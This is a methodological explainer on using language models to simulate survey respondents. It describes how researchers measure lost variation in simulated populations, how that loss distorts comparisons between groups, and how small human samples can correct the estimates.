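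The effective number of dimensions for 15 questions can be at most 15. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. When calculated from correlations, as it was here, it depends only on the average squared correlation between questions. These values imply a typical correlation of about 0.20 among people and 0.36 to 0.38 in the models. On an average question, Gemini's answers varied nearly as much as people's, but across all 15 questions they had about half as many dimensions.

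### A population as a cloud of points

To test whole populations, Xiao and colleagues treated each respondent's answers to a 44-question personality questionnaire as a point in a space with 44 dimensions, and a population as a cloud of such points. They created personas from 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes and kept 1,144 after discarding those that were incomplete or impossible, such as a five-year-old accountant. Eight models, four of them with extra training for role-play, answered the questionnaire as each persona. The comparison group was 2,058 Americans who had filled in the same questionnaire.

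Their first measure, coverage, is the share of real people who have a simulated neighbour. For each real person j, let r_k(j) be the distance to the k-th nearest other real person. Then

coverage = (1/N) · Σ_j [distance from j to the nearest persona ≤ r_k(j)]

where N is the number of real people and the square bracket is again 1 for true and 0 for false. Coverage is low when the personas crowd into one part of the human cloud or lie outside it.

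The Hopkins statistic measures clumping. It picks m random places in the region the personas occupy and measures the distance u_t from each to the nearest persona. It also picks m personas and measures the distance w_t from each to its nearest neighbour:

H = Σ_t u_t / (Σ_t u_t + Σ_t w_t)

If the personas lie at random, the two kinds of distance are about equal and H is near 0.5. If they form tight clumps with empty space between them, H is higher, because each persona has a close neighbour while most random places are far from any persona. If those distances average 1 and 3, for example, H is 0.75. An H well below 0.5 means the personas are spaced more regularly than they would be at random, like points on a grid.

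Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent ways there are to differ from a given persona. Doubling the distance from a point on a line takes in twice as many neighbours, but on a plane it takes in four times as many and in a room eight times. If r_l is the distance to the l-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

LID = −1 / [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{l=1}^{k−1} ln(r_l / r_k) ]

Neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, as on a line, give an estimated dimension of 1.3. Distances of 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, as on a plane, give 2.5. Both estimates are somewhat high because four neighbours are very few. The measure is needed alongside coverage because a thin line can wind through a cloud and pass near almost everyone. Such a line has a coverage of 0.89 in one of the paper's illustrations.

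The last two columns of the table concern the personality traits that the researchers wrote into the personas.

| | Coverage | Effective options | LID | Hopkins | Fidelity | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 3.69 | 14.4 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 2.98 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 3.23 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 2.35 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
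| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 3.36 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.44 | 3.02 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 3.58 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 1.36 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 4.49 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, but its answers varied in only half as many dimensions as people's. HER-32B used almost as many answer options as people did, but reached only 38 per cent of people. MiniMax-M2-Her used more options than people, varied in more dimensions and showed no clumping. It would have looked best on those three measures, but almost all of its personas were outside the region where real people are.

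Xiao and colleagues repeated the measurements on random subsets of between 50 and 1,100 personas. As the subsets grew, coverage and LID rose slowly but stayed far below the human values, while H moved further from 0.5. Extra training for role-play lowered coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 in the Llama pair. In the Qwen series, coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after training on example role-play and was 0.38 in HER-32B, which also had reinforcement learning.

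Some of the shortfall may come from the comparison. The human score of 1.00 is a ceiling that a second sample of people wouldn't quite reach. If k were 5, 1,144 new respondents would be expected to score about 0.89. The personas also came from six countries and had randomly combined traits, so even a perfect model wouldn't have exactly matched the answers of the 2,058 Americans in the human sample. Xiao and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a worldwide human sample would be harder to cover and would make the models look worse, but the personas and respondents still came from different populations. The test also included no GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

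### Faithful personas and exaggerated groups

Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits, including extraversion. Fidelity in the table is the rank correlation between personas' assigned levels and their questionnaire scores. The gap is Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of the high and low groups divided by the standard deviation within them.

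All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 had gaps of more than 7. At that distance, even the least outgoing "high" persona is more outgoing than nearly every "low" one. A model can easily keep the two groups in the right order by pushing them to opposite ends of the scale, so a developer who optimises only for fidelity may get a population of extreme personas.

Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with typical human group differences of 0.1 to 0.5 and call a gap of 2 huge. That standard is too strict because it comes from groups such as men and women, not from people selected for being high or low on the trait itself. Sorting people by a normally distributed score and comparing the top third with the bottom third gives a d of about 4.1. If the sorting uses a different test that correlates with the first at 0.8, d is about 2.4. By this standard, the gaps of Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B are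 not clearly unrealistic, but those of 7.7 to 13.7 are still far too large.

Other attributes appeared too rarely. When the personas introduced themselves in free text, 89 per cent mentioned their gender and 86 per cent their country, but only 30 per cent mentioned their age and 23 per cent their social class. A builder comparing classes should therefore check whether class affects the answers.

### Variety that is only noise

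MiniMax-M2-Her's many dimensions could reflect complex personas or random answers. Xiao and colleagues had each persona write three self-introductions, then measured how much of the variation in wording came from differences between personas. This share was 17 per cent for MiniMax, so introductions by the same persona differed almost as much as introductions by different personas. It was 51 per cent for Qwen3-4B, but many of its introductions followed a template.

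The same check works for survey answers. Test–retest reliability is the share of their variance that comes from differences between personas:

reliability = Var(E[Y | persona]) / Var(Y)

A researcher can estimate reliability by asking every persona the same question in two independent calls and correlating the answers. Bang and colleagues compared the personas' reliability with that of people who answered the same questions ten days apart. They tried several common remedies for excess correlation between opinions, including higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and longer backstories. With a Qwen model, these remedies weakened the correlations, but reliability fell to between 33 and 59 per cent of the human level. Random answers pull every correlation towards zero, so a noisy population can pass a check for excess correlation even if its personas are no more distinct. At temperature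 zero the test is uninformative, because repeating a call gives the same answer whether or not the personas differ in realistic ways.

### People whom no persona resembles

Coverage only records whether a real person has a simulated neighbour, so a population just outside the human cloud and one far away from it can both score zero. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, keep the distances. For each real person they find the nearest simulated one, and they take the 95th percentile of those distances, which describes the people whom the simulation represents worst. They then divide by the same percentile for distances between real people. If H→G means from each real person to the nearest generated one, the two ratios are

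respondent coverage gap = d95(H→G) / d95(H→H)

off-support ratio = d95(G→H) / d95(H→H)

The off-support ratio rises when some simulated people resemble no real respondent. Both this ratio and the coverage gap are about 1 when a second human sample replaces the simulated people. If the coverage gap is above 1 and the off-support ratio is below 1, the simulated people are all plausible but cluster around typical respondents.

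Six language models answered 100 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and 100 from the American National Election Studies (ANES). The researchers compared 100 simulated people at a time with 100 real people who shared traits such as sex and age. They also built three populations without a language model. The first drew each answer independently, using the shares of real people who gave each answer to that question. The second used a Gaussian copula to also reproduce the correlations between pairs of questions. The third used a latent class model that divided people into two types, each with its own answer shares.

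| | WVS: coverage gap | WVS: off-support | ANES: coverage gap | ANES: off-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Latent classes | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| gemma-4-12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |

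All six models did worse than independent draws, in which each of a person's answers is drawn without regard to the others. The comparison favors the three statistical methods, because they were fitted to the same respondents used in the test, while the models had only a short persona. Still, independent draws reproduce every question's answer shares almost perfectly and leave some people uncovered, so matching the shares on separate questions does not guarantee that a simulation covers the population.

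They also pass one published test of correlations, scoring 0.994 on the WVS, where two halves of the human sample score 0.995 against each other. The score depends only on how answer shares differ between groups, so shuffling each question's answers among a group's members doesn't change it, even though this breaks up each person's set of opinions. A builder who reports a correlation score should check whether the correlations are calculated across individuals or across group averages.

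Increasing the number of simulated people reduced the coverage gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that size had coverage gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the WVS, while independent draws reached 1.00. If the trend continued, the models would need 500,000 to 700,000 simulated people per group. Two stronger models, gpt-5.4 and gemini-3.1-pro, did slightly better than independent draws on the ANES but worse than the copula.

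Varying the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed each model's coverage gap by at most 0.033. The off-support ratio rose with the temperature, so the extra randomness mostly produced simulated people unlike anyone in the survey.

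## What lost variation does to comparisons between groups

Most people who build a simulated population want to compare groups, for example to learn whether Black and White residents trust the council equally or whether an advertisement works better on younger people. Lost variation can hide a real difference between groups, create a false one, or change the size of a difference, depending on where the variation was lost.

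### Missing groups

In the earlier weighting example, 40 per cent of White personas agreed with a statement, against 50 per cent of Hispanic, 70 per cent of Black and 60 per cent of Asian personas. The census-weighted average was 47 per cent. If the model makes everyone White, the average falls to 40 per cent and the analyst can't estimate any racial difference. The error in the average is

error = Σ_g p_g · (m_White − m_g)

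where p_g is a group's share of the census population and m_g is the percentage of that group who agree. Here it is 0.19 × (−10) + 0.13 × (−30) + 0.08 × (−20), or −7.4 points.

The error can also be small. If only Asian people differed from White people, by the same 20 points, the average would be off by 1.6 points, which most readers would call a good match to a poll. A correct overall figure is therefore no evidence that the data represents minorities.

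A handful of minority personas hardly helps. Statistical software will still report an estimate of the gap between 996 White personas and four others, but that estimate has a standard error of about 25 percentage points.

A simulation can also give everyone in an occupation the same race, as with the housekeepers and engineers in the first section. Suppose 70 per cent of housekeepers and 40 per cent of engineers support a higher minimum wage, whatever their race. In the real population of that example, 58 per cent of Hispanic workers and 52 per cent of White workers support it. In the simulated population, every Hispanic worker is a housekeeper and every White worker is an engineer, so support is 70 per cent among Hispanic workers and 40 per cent among White workers. The gap grows from 6 points to 30, even though the simulation has the right level of support in each occupation. Adjusting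 for occupation can't correct this, because the data contain no Hispanic engineers or White housekeepers.

### Small gaps that look large

Supplying race keeps every group in the data, but response collapse can still distort the comparison. For two groups of n people each, with standard deviation s within each group, the usual test statistic is

t = gap / (s · √(2/n))

Suppose the mean answers of two groups of 200 people differ by 0.1 on a five-point scale. With a standard deviation of 1.0, t is 1.0, and the difference is not statistically significant. If simulated personas show the same gap but have a standard deviation of 0.4, t is 2.5, and the analyst reports a significant difference. An analyst who used the simulated standard deviation to plan a follow-up study would also calculate that about 250 people per group are enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, when the study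 needs about 1,570.

That example assumes that the model gets the gap right, which it often won't. Suppose a simulation multiplies the gap between group averages by a and the spread within groups by w. It then multiplies both t and Cohen's d (the gap divided by the spread within groups) by a/w.

| What the simulation does | a | w | Gap | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
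| Narrows each group | 1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Narrows everything equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Makes the groups alike | 0.4 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Exaggerates the groups and narrows each | 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 4.0 |

A researcher can tell which row applies by comparing both the gap between groups, in scale points, and the standard deviation within each group with human figures. Knowing only that the answers vary too little is not enough.

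Researchers can also make a simulated sample about as large as their budget allows. With 20,000 personas per group, a gap of 0.1 between group means gives a t-statistic of 10, even with a realistic spread. A significant result shows that the model responds differently to the two descriptions, but the people they describe may or may not differ in the same way.

### A thousand personas, fifty descriptions

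The formula for t assumes independent answers. If many personas share a description and give nearly the same answer, the effective sample size is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of personas per description and ρ is the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between descriptions. Suppose 1,000 personas use 50 descriptions, 20 times each, and ρ is 0.95. The effective sample size is then about 52.

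If the means of two groups of 500 differ by 0.15, with a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary formula gives a t-statistic of 2.4. Allowing for the repeated descriptions reduces it to about 0.5. This problem is easy to create by accident, as in Doudkin's panels.

In the extreme case, a study uses one description per group, such as "You are a Black woman", and sends it to the model 500 times. The researchers can then estimate precisely how the model answers that description, but they learn nothing about how answers differ among Black women with different jobs, ages or opinions. The simplest safeguard is to average the answers to each description and treat each average as one observation.

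### Good averages with the wrong relationships

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) compared synthetic answers with the American National Election Studies. Li, Li and Qiu summarise the results in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025). The synthetic answers were similar to the human ones on average but varied less. The regression coefficients linking people's traits to their opinions often differed markedly from the human ones, and some had the opposite sign.

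A regression coefficient estimates how much opinion differs with one trait when the other traits stay the same. A reversed sign could lead an analyst to report that older people like a party less than younger people do, when in fact they like it more. Reduced variation within groups can't reverse the sign by itself, because it doesn't change which group has the higher average. The simulated group averages must also be in the wrong order.

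### Results that change with the level of detail

Li, Li and Qiu tested whether a model's answers for broad groups agree with its answers for the smaller groups inside them. In a real survey they must. If r stands for race,

P(answer | woman) = Σ_r P(r | woman) · P(answer | woman of race r)

Nothing enforces this rule when each description is a separate prompt. The researchers built personas from sex, then added race, education and religion, which gave 395 combinations at the most detailed level. GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 answered two questions from the 2020 election survey, on abortion and on unauthorised immigrants. The researchers used the probabilities the models assigned to each option, so sampling temperature did not affect the results.

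When the personas had up to three traits, the leading answer on abortion from GPT-4 and the largest Llama was that it should always be a woman's personal choice. When the personas also stated a religion, the leading answer became that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life.

Religion does predict views on abortion, so adding it should change some personas' answers. The total shouldn't move this much, though, because the broader groups already included religious people. The shift may be this large because the models treat a label such as "Protestant" or "Roman Catholic" as decisive, although many people with those labels support abortion rights.

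The researchers also calculated the chance that an answer drawn from the model would match one drawn from real people in the same group. For women simulated by GPT-4, this chance was about 0.5 when the persona specified only sex. It was about 0.35 when the researchers combined the answers of women described by all four traits, so adding detail made the result for women as a whole less accurate.

This measure needs careful interpretation because it gives higher scores to collapsed answers. Always choosing each group's most common answer on abortion scores 0.56 across the 395 groups, weighted by size. GPT-4 scored 0.49, and a model that exactly reproduced every group's real distribution would score only 0.44. The disagreement between levels is better evidence because it also appears in the distributions.

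Variety within the detailed groups was low too. Li, Li and Qiu measured this with the variation ratio, which is 1 minus the share of a group that gave the most common answer. They counted the groups with a ratio below 0.05, where more than 95 per cent gave the same answer.

| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | nearly 100% |
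| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | nearly 100% |

The human figures are probably too high. The survey had 6,475 respondents, an average of 16 per combination, so many combinations must contain only one or two people, and a group of one is always unanimous. The models' real excess is therefore likely to be larger than it appears in the table, and the apparent match between Llama 70B and people on abortion may not be real.

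On immigration, the models' answers were more consistent across levels of detail, mainly because nearly every persona gave the same answer. Consistency across levels is a useful check only if the groups also give different answers from one another.

### What a country's name contributes

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, examined differences between countries. The study drew 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey and had two small open models answer 42 questions as each respondent. The main results come from Qwen 2.5 7B. For each question, Wang correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones.

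With only gender, age and birth year in the persona, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone also gave 0.52. A profile of 20 variables gave 0.44. Giving respondents the wrong country produced worse results than leaving the country out.

The personas carried almost no information about individuals. Within countries, the median correlation between a persona's answer and the real respondent's was below 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a simple regression on five demographic traits. When Wang ran the simulation twice, 95 per cent of the variance within countries was random variation between runs.

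The model also ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions. The correlation was most negative, at −0.82, for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Ten of the 11 were among the 13 questions whose answer scales ran opposite to their wording, where, for example, a high number meant disagreement. The original prompts for these questions gave a range such as 1 to 5 without explaining what the ends meant.

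Wang then named both ends of the scale in words. Adding the country's name had made the rankings worse on the reversed questions in the original format, but with the ends named, it improved them on eight of the ten tested. A simulation can reverse a group difference in this way even when the model has the right associations with each group, and one extra line in the prompt can prevent it.

A simulation can rank countries correctly and still understate the differences between them. With the full profile, the simulated country averages were only 0.28 times as spread out as the real ones (a = 0.28), and the standard deviation within countries was about 0.6 times the human figure (w ≈ 0.6). A typical difference between countries would therefore be about a quarter of its real size in scale points and about half its real size as a Cohen's d.

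These gaps shrank, but gaps between US parties grew in the surveys that Bang and colleagues simulated. Li, Li and Qiu cite Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), who also found shrinking, with far less variance between subpopulations in models' answers than in people's. Models may exaggerate differences along traits they associate strongly with the question, such as party when the question is about taxes, and nearly ignore other traits. Wang reports a result from Bisbee and colleagues that fits this explanation, in which demographic traits added little to predictions once the prompt contained party and ideology. But the studies used different models and questions, so the explanation remains a guess.

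### Twins built from 500 answers

A model given detailed records of real people should preserve more of the differences between them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or accept hiring by algorithm. They gave GPT-4.1 each of 1,784 participants' answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then had it answer the new questions as that participant.

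The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for personas that contained only 14 demographic facts.

The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 human standard deviations on a typical outcome. Whether that damages a comparison depends on how the error is distributed, since

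simulated gap = real gap + (error in group A − error in group B)

If both groups' twins are too trusting by the same amount, the errors cancel and the gap between the groups is correct. Peng and colleagues found that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so it is not safe to assume that the errors are equal.

Peng and colleagues also found that the full twins' answers were closer to those of the demographics-only personas than to those of the people themselves, with average distances of 0.13 and 0.25 of the answer scale. They take this as a sign of stereotyping. Some of the closeness would occur anyway, because one model produced both sets of answers and both reflect its tendencies. Still, anyone who compares groups of such twins is partly comparing how the model portrays those groups.

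### Significant effects where people showed none

Many simulations compare randomly assigned conditions, such as two versions of an advertisement. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 published experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), the models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions. In an interaction, an effect depends on another factor, such as the participant's group, so the lower figure is more relevant to subgroup comparisons.

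The models often produced larger effects than people had, and they gave significant results where the original experiments had found none. Low variation only partly explains these significant results. If two conditions have the same effect on the model, about 5 per cent of tests will be significant by chance, however little its answers vary. The rate rises above that only if the model responds differently to the two conditions, though a very slight difference is enough when its answers vary little.

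Some effects that appeared in the simulations but not in the original studies may be real, because the original studies may have been too small to detect them. Failing to find an effect in people never proves that it is zero. But one experiment in the next study gives a reason for doubt, because the same model produced significant effects in opposite directions depending on how the researchers described the participants.

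### Interviews against demographics alone

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compares simulations of the same people based on different descriptions of them. An automated interviewer spoke for about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults, who also completed surveys and five experiments. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the study, then simulated each participant from demographic facts, the interview, survey answers, or the interview and survey together. Several of the researchers have stakes in companies that develop such simulations, although they collected the data before those companies existed.

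The table gives the effect in each experiment as Cohen's d.

| Experiment | People | Demographics only | Interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and perceived harm | 0.41 | 2.52 | 0.81 |
| Fairness and emotion | 0.37 | 5.61 | 2.71 |
| Third parties in a conflict | 0.90 | 7.38 | 5.18 |
| Harming dehumanised people | 0.04 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 32.37 | 1.62 |

The d of 32.37 reflects near-total response collapse in an experiment. All 513 demographics-only personas in one condition chose the same option, and only one of the 539 in the other condition did. With almost no variation within either condition, d loses its usual meaning.

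In the experiment on harming dehumanised people, the effect was not significant among human participants. It was significant and positive among personas built only from demographics, and significant and negative (−0.16) among personas built from survey answers. Personas built from interviews, with or without survey answers, showed no significant effect, which matched the human result.

Across the five experiments, the median simulated effect was 8.2 times the human one with demographics alone and 4.9 times with interviews and surveys. On a logarithmic scale, 54 per cent of the excess with demographics alone and 37 per cent with interviews and surveys came from answers that varied too little within conditions. The rest came from larger differences between conditions. If an effect is nine times the human one and half of the excess on this scale is due to too little variation, restoring the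 human spread would still leave the effect three times the human one.

A human study planned from these simulated effects would recruit too few people. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the real effect of power on trust requires 145 people per condition. Calculations based on the simulated effects give two per condition for the demographics-only result and eight for the one from interviews and surveys.

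With interviews alone, Opus 5.5 overstated effects by a median factor of 5.2, compared with 3.3 for the older GPT-4o, even though Opus predicted individual survey answers more accurately.

### Differences between subgroups in the same experiments

Park and colleagues then asked whether each effect differed between subgroups. They split the participants by ideology, party, gender, race, age and education, which gave 30 comparisons across the five experiments. Among people, two of the 30 differences were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. The table shows the simulations' results. Its last two rows are for Qwen3.5 27B, an open model that the researchers had trained on other participants' answers to the same experiments.

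| Simulation | Significant differences | Not found in people | Median size relative to people | Correlation with people's differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 12 | 12 | 5.5 | −0.06 |
| Interview | 10 | 8 | 2.3 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 12 | 11 | 2.1 | 0.26 |
| Trained, interview and survey | 6 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| Trained, demographics only | 2 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.27 |

An analyst with only the demographic personas would conclude that these effects vary widely across American society, but none of the 12 differences appears in the human data. Interviews and surveys more than halved the typical size of the differences, but 11 of the 12 significant ones still did not appear in the human data. Training on demographics alone caused the opposite error, removing nearly all differences between subgroups.

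The human results are imprecise. With about 1,000 participants split across two conditions and two subgroups, each of the four cells has about 250 people. The standard error of a difference between two effects is then about √(4/250), or 0.13, so the difference must reach roughly 0.25 to be significant. Some of the differences found only in the simulations may therefore be real but too small to detect among these participants.

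The same imprecision makes the simulations' exaggeration look smaller in the table than it is. Even if the true difference between two subgroups were zero, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.1 in the human data, and this noise inflates the figure used as the divisor.

Rich descriptions improved ordinary survey answers more. The standard deviation of simulated answers rose from 0.70 of the human value with demographics alone to 0.87 with interviews and surveys. The average absolute correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 among people. The simulations still exaggerated the gap between liberals and conservatives, but much less than before.

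Accuracy also became more even across education levels, with the gap between the best- and worst-predicted levels falling from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points. When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, their consistency differed by 3.5 points between education levels, and the groups that the model predicted worst were also among the least consistent. Some of the uneven accuracy that Peng and colleagues found may therefore come from people changing their answers. The accuracy gap between racial groups was small with either description, at 1.8 and 2.9 points, but equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the simulated differences between those groups are right.

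### Comparisons that did match people

The best results are for ranking effects by size. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulated effect sizes correlated with human ones at 0.92 when the model had both interviews and surveys, but with so few experiments the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a larger test in which a model's predictions of 476 treatment effects correlated with human results at 0.85, even for studies that were not public when the model was trained.

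Simulated effects can correlate highly with real ones even when they are severely inflated, because multiplying every effect by five leaves the correlation unchanged. Researchers have therefore proposed using simulations to pick the most promising of several interventions instead of estimating how well each will work. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses this idea and warns that the rankings are less precise than they look. A clear winner among ten messages may be worth testing on people first, but the order of the third and fourth probably means little.

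Simulated differences between groups match the real ones less consistently. Wang's simulated country averages tracked the real ones well on trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, with correlations near 0.80. Wang suggests that models do better on subjects people often discuss in public, such as trust in institutions, than on private matters such as feeling safe walking home after dark. Overall, though, even average opinions were estimated better by taking the average of each country's neighbours, without a language model. This gave a median correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the model, and came closer to the real values on 41 of the 42 questions.

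## Correcting and validating a simulation with human data

Simulated differences between groups are unreliable enough that a researcher needs real answers from each group, either to correct the simulation or to learn that it isn't worth correcting. Weighting, the most familiar correction, requires only population totals, but it can do very little once a group has nearly disappeared from the simulated sample.

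### What weights can and cannot repair

Suppose only four of 1,000 personas belong to a group that should make up 20 per cent of the population. The four should count as 200 people, so each gets a weight of 200/4, or 50. The other 996 should count as 800, so each gets a weight of about 0.803.

The group's share is now right, but the results are much less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted personas that would give the same precision. The usual formula, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is

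n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

The weights add up to 1,000, so the numerator is 1,000², or 1,000,000. The denominator is 4 × 50² + 996 × 0.803², or about 10,643, which gives an effective sample size of about 94. If one of the four personas with a weight of 50 changes its answer to a yes-or-no question, the overall result moves by five percentage points.

| Personas in the group | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
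|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2 | 900 |
| 40 | 5 | 600 |
| 4 | 50 | 94 |
| 0 | none possible | – |

Pollsters accept large weights because finding more people from a rare group is expensive. That reason doesn't apply to a simulation, where generating another 196 personas costs very little.

If a group is missing from the source of the personas, neither weights nor more draws will help. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, had this problem with personas from NVIDIA's Korean set, which includes nobody under 19. The survey's youngest group was aged 10 to 19, so every simulated "teen" was 19. Their estimated media use differed from that of real 19-year-olds by about 7 percentage points and from that of the whole age group by about 12.

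Weighting also doesn't change the personas' answers. If four personas repeat a stereotype, weighting them up by a factor of 50 gives the stereotype 50 times the influence. Bang and colleagues tried reweighting personas so that their answers matched published totals. With a Qwen model, the error in the correlations between opinions was 1.65 without reweighting and 1.67 with it.

### Measuring the error on real people

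A small human sample can correct the answers, provided the researcher also simulates the people in it. In prediction-powered inference, the researcher

1. asks n real people the question;
2. simulates an answer for each of those people from their own attributes;
3. simulates answers for a much larger set of N other people, whose attributes are known but whose answers are not;
4. uses the difference between the real and simulated answers in the small sample to correct the average of the large one.

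If y is a real answer and ŷ a simulated one, the estimate of the population mean is

estimate = λ · (1/N) · Σ_i ŷ_i + (1/n) · Σ_j (y_j − λ · ŷ_j)

The first sum covers the large simulated set and the second covers the human sample. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the simulation counts. At λ = 0 the estimate is just the human average.

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the idea of correcting a simulation with human data to survey statistics of the 1980s and 1990s, which combined a human sample with a model's predictions for everyone else.

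Here is an invented example with 2,000 simulated and 100 real people in each of two groups. The question is whether they trust the local council, and λ is 1.

| | Black adults | White adults | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large simulation | 80% | 45% | 35 |
| Real people | 62% | 50% | 12 |
| Simulations of those same people | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Real minus simulated (points) | −16 | +6 | – |
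| Corrected separately by group | 64% | 51% | 13 |
| One correction for everyone | 75% | 40% | 35 |

For Black adults the corrected figure is 80 − 16 = 64 per cent. The last row uses the average of the two errors, −5 points, for both groups. If the groups are equally large, both methods give the same overall trust of 57.5 per cent. But the single correction leaves the false gap of 35 points unchanged because it shifts both groups by the same amount, so a study that compares groups needs a separate correction for each.

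The mixed-subjects design of Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) uses model answers as additional observations alongside human ones, but the human answers have to determine how much weight the simulated ones get. Simply pooling the 100 real and 2,000 simulated Black adults in the example would give 79 per cent, almost the same as the uncorrected simulation.

### How many people a simulation is worth

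The gain in precision depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated answers for the same people. With a very large simulated set and the best choice of λ,

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ²)

When simulated answers have a correlation of 0.8 with real ones, combining them with data from 100 real people gives an estimate as precise as one from 278 real people alone. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built from 500 answers per person had an average correlation of 0.2, which raises the equivalent sample from 100 people to 104.

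A bad choice of λ can make the estimate less precise than one from the human data alone. If real and simulated answers have equal variance and ρ is 0.2, setting λ to 1 makes the estimate from the 100 people only about as precise as one from 63 people without the simulation, because the correction adds more noise than the simulation removes.

The same calculation applies within each group. With ten real people, a percentage near 60 has a standard error of about 15 points, and a simulation whose answers have a correlation of 0.2 with theirs barely reduces it. Small groups therefore gain little from the correction unless the model predicts their members' answers well or the researcher recruits more members.

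### Tests with 100 people or fewer

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on three questions from US surveys, about calorie intake, living standards and the Supreme Court. It used four small or mid-sized models and 100 human answers per question. The table gives averages over the three questions, with errors as percentages of the true mean.

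| Simulation | Error, uncorrected | Error, λ = 1 | Error, λ tuned | Change in effective sample, λ = 1 | Change in effective sample, λ tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 56% | 11% | 4% | −32% | +4% |
| Personas from earlier answers | 51% | 9% | 5% | −36% | +7% |
| Fine-tuned on the same survey | 35% | 7% | 3% | −37% | +2% |
| Fine-tuned on other surveys | 86% | 19% | 3% | −43% | +1% |

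The errors fell sharply, mostly because of the data from the 100 people. The tuned λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the question, so the corrected estimates were mostly human averages. The last column better measures what the simulation added, which was equivalent to about one to seven extra respondents. The best single result, for personas answering the calorie question, was equivalent to 14 extra respondents.

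Krsteski and colleagues also checked subgroups on the calorie question, using a fine-tuned model.

| Group | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Men | 13.9% | 8.7% |
| White | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| Black | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Mexican American | 7.8% | 4.8% |

The correction also improved the results for two income groups, bringing the total to six groups out of seven. But it recentred everyone's answers on one overall estimate, as in the last row of the invented example, so it couldn't correct the gaps between groups. Correcting each group separately would have been difficult because a sample of 100 from this survey would contain only about 22 Black respondents.

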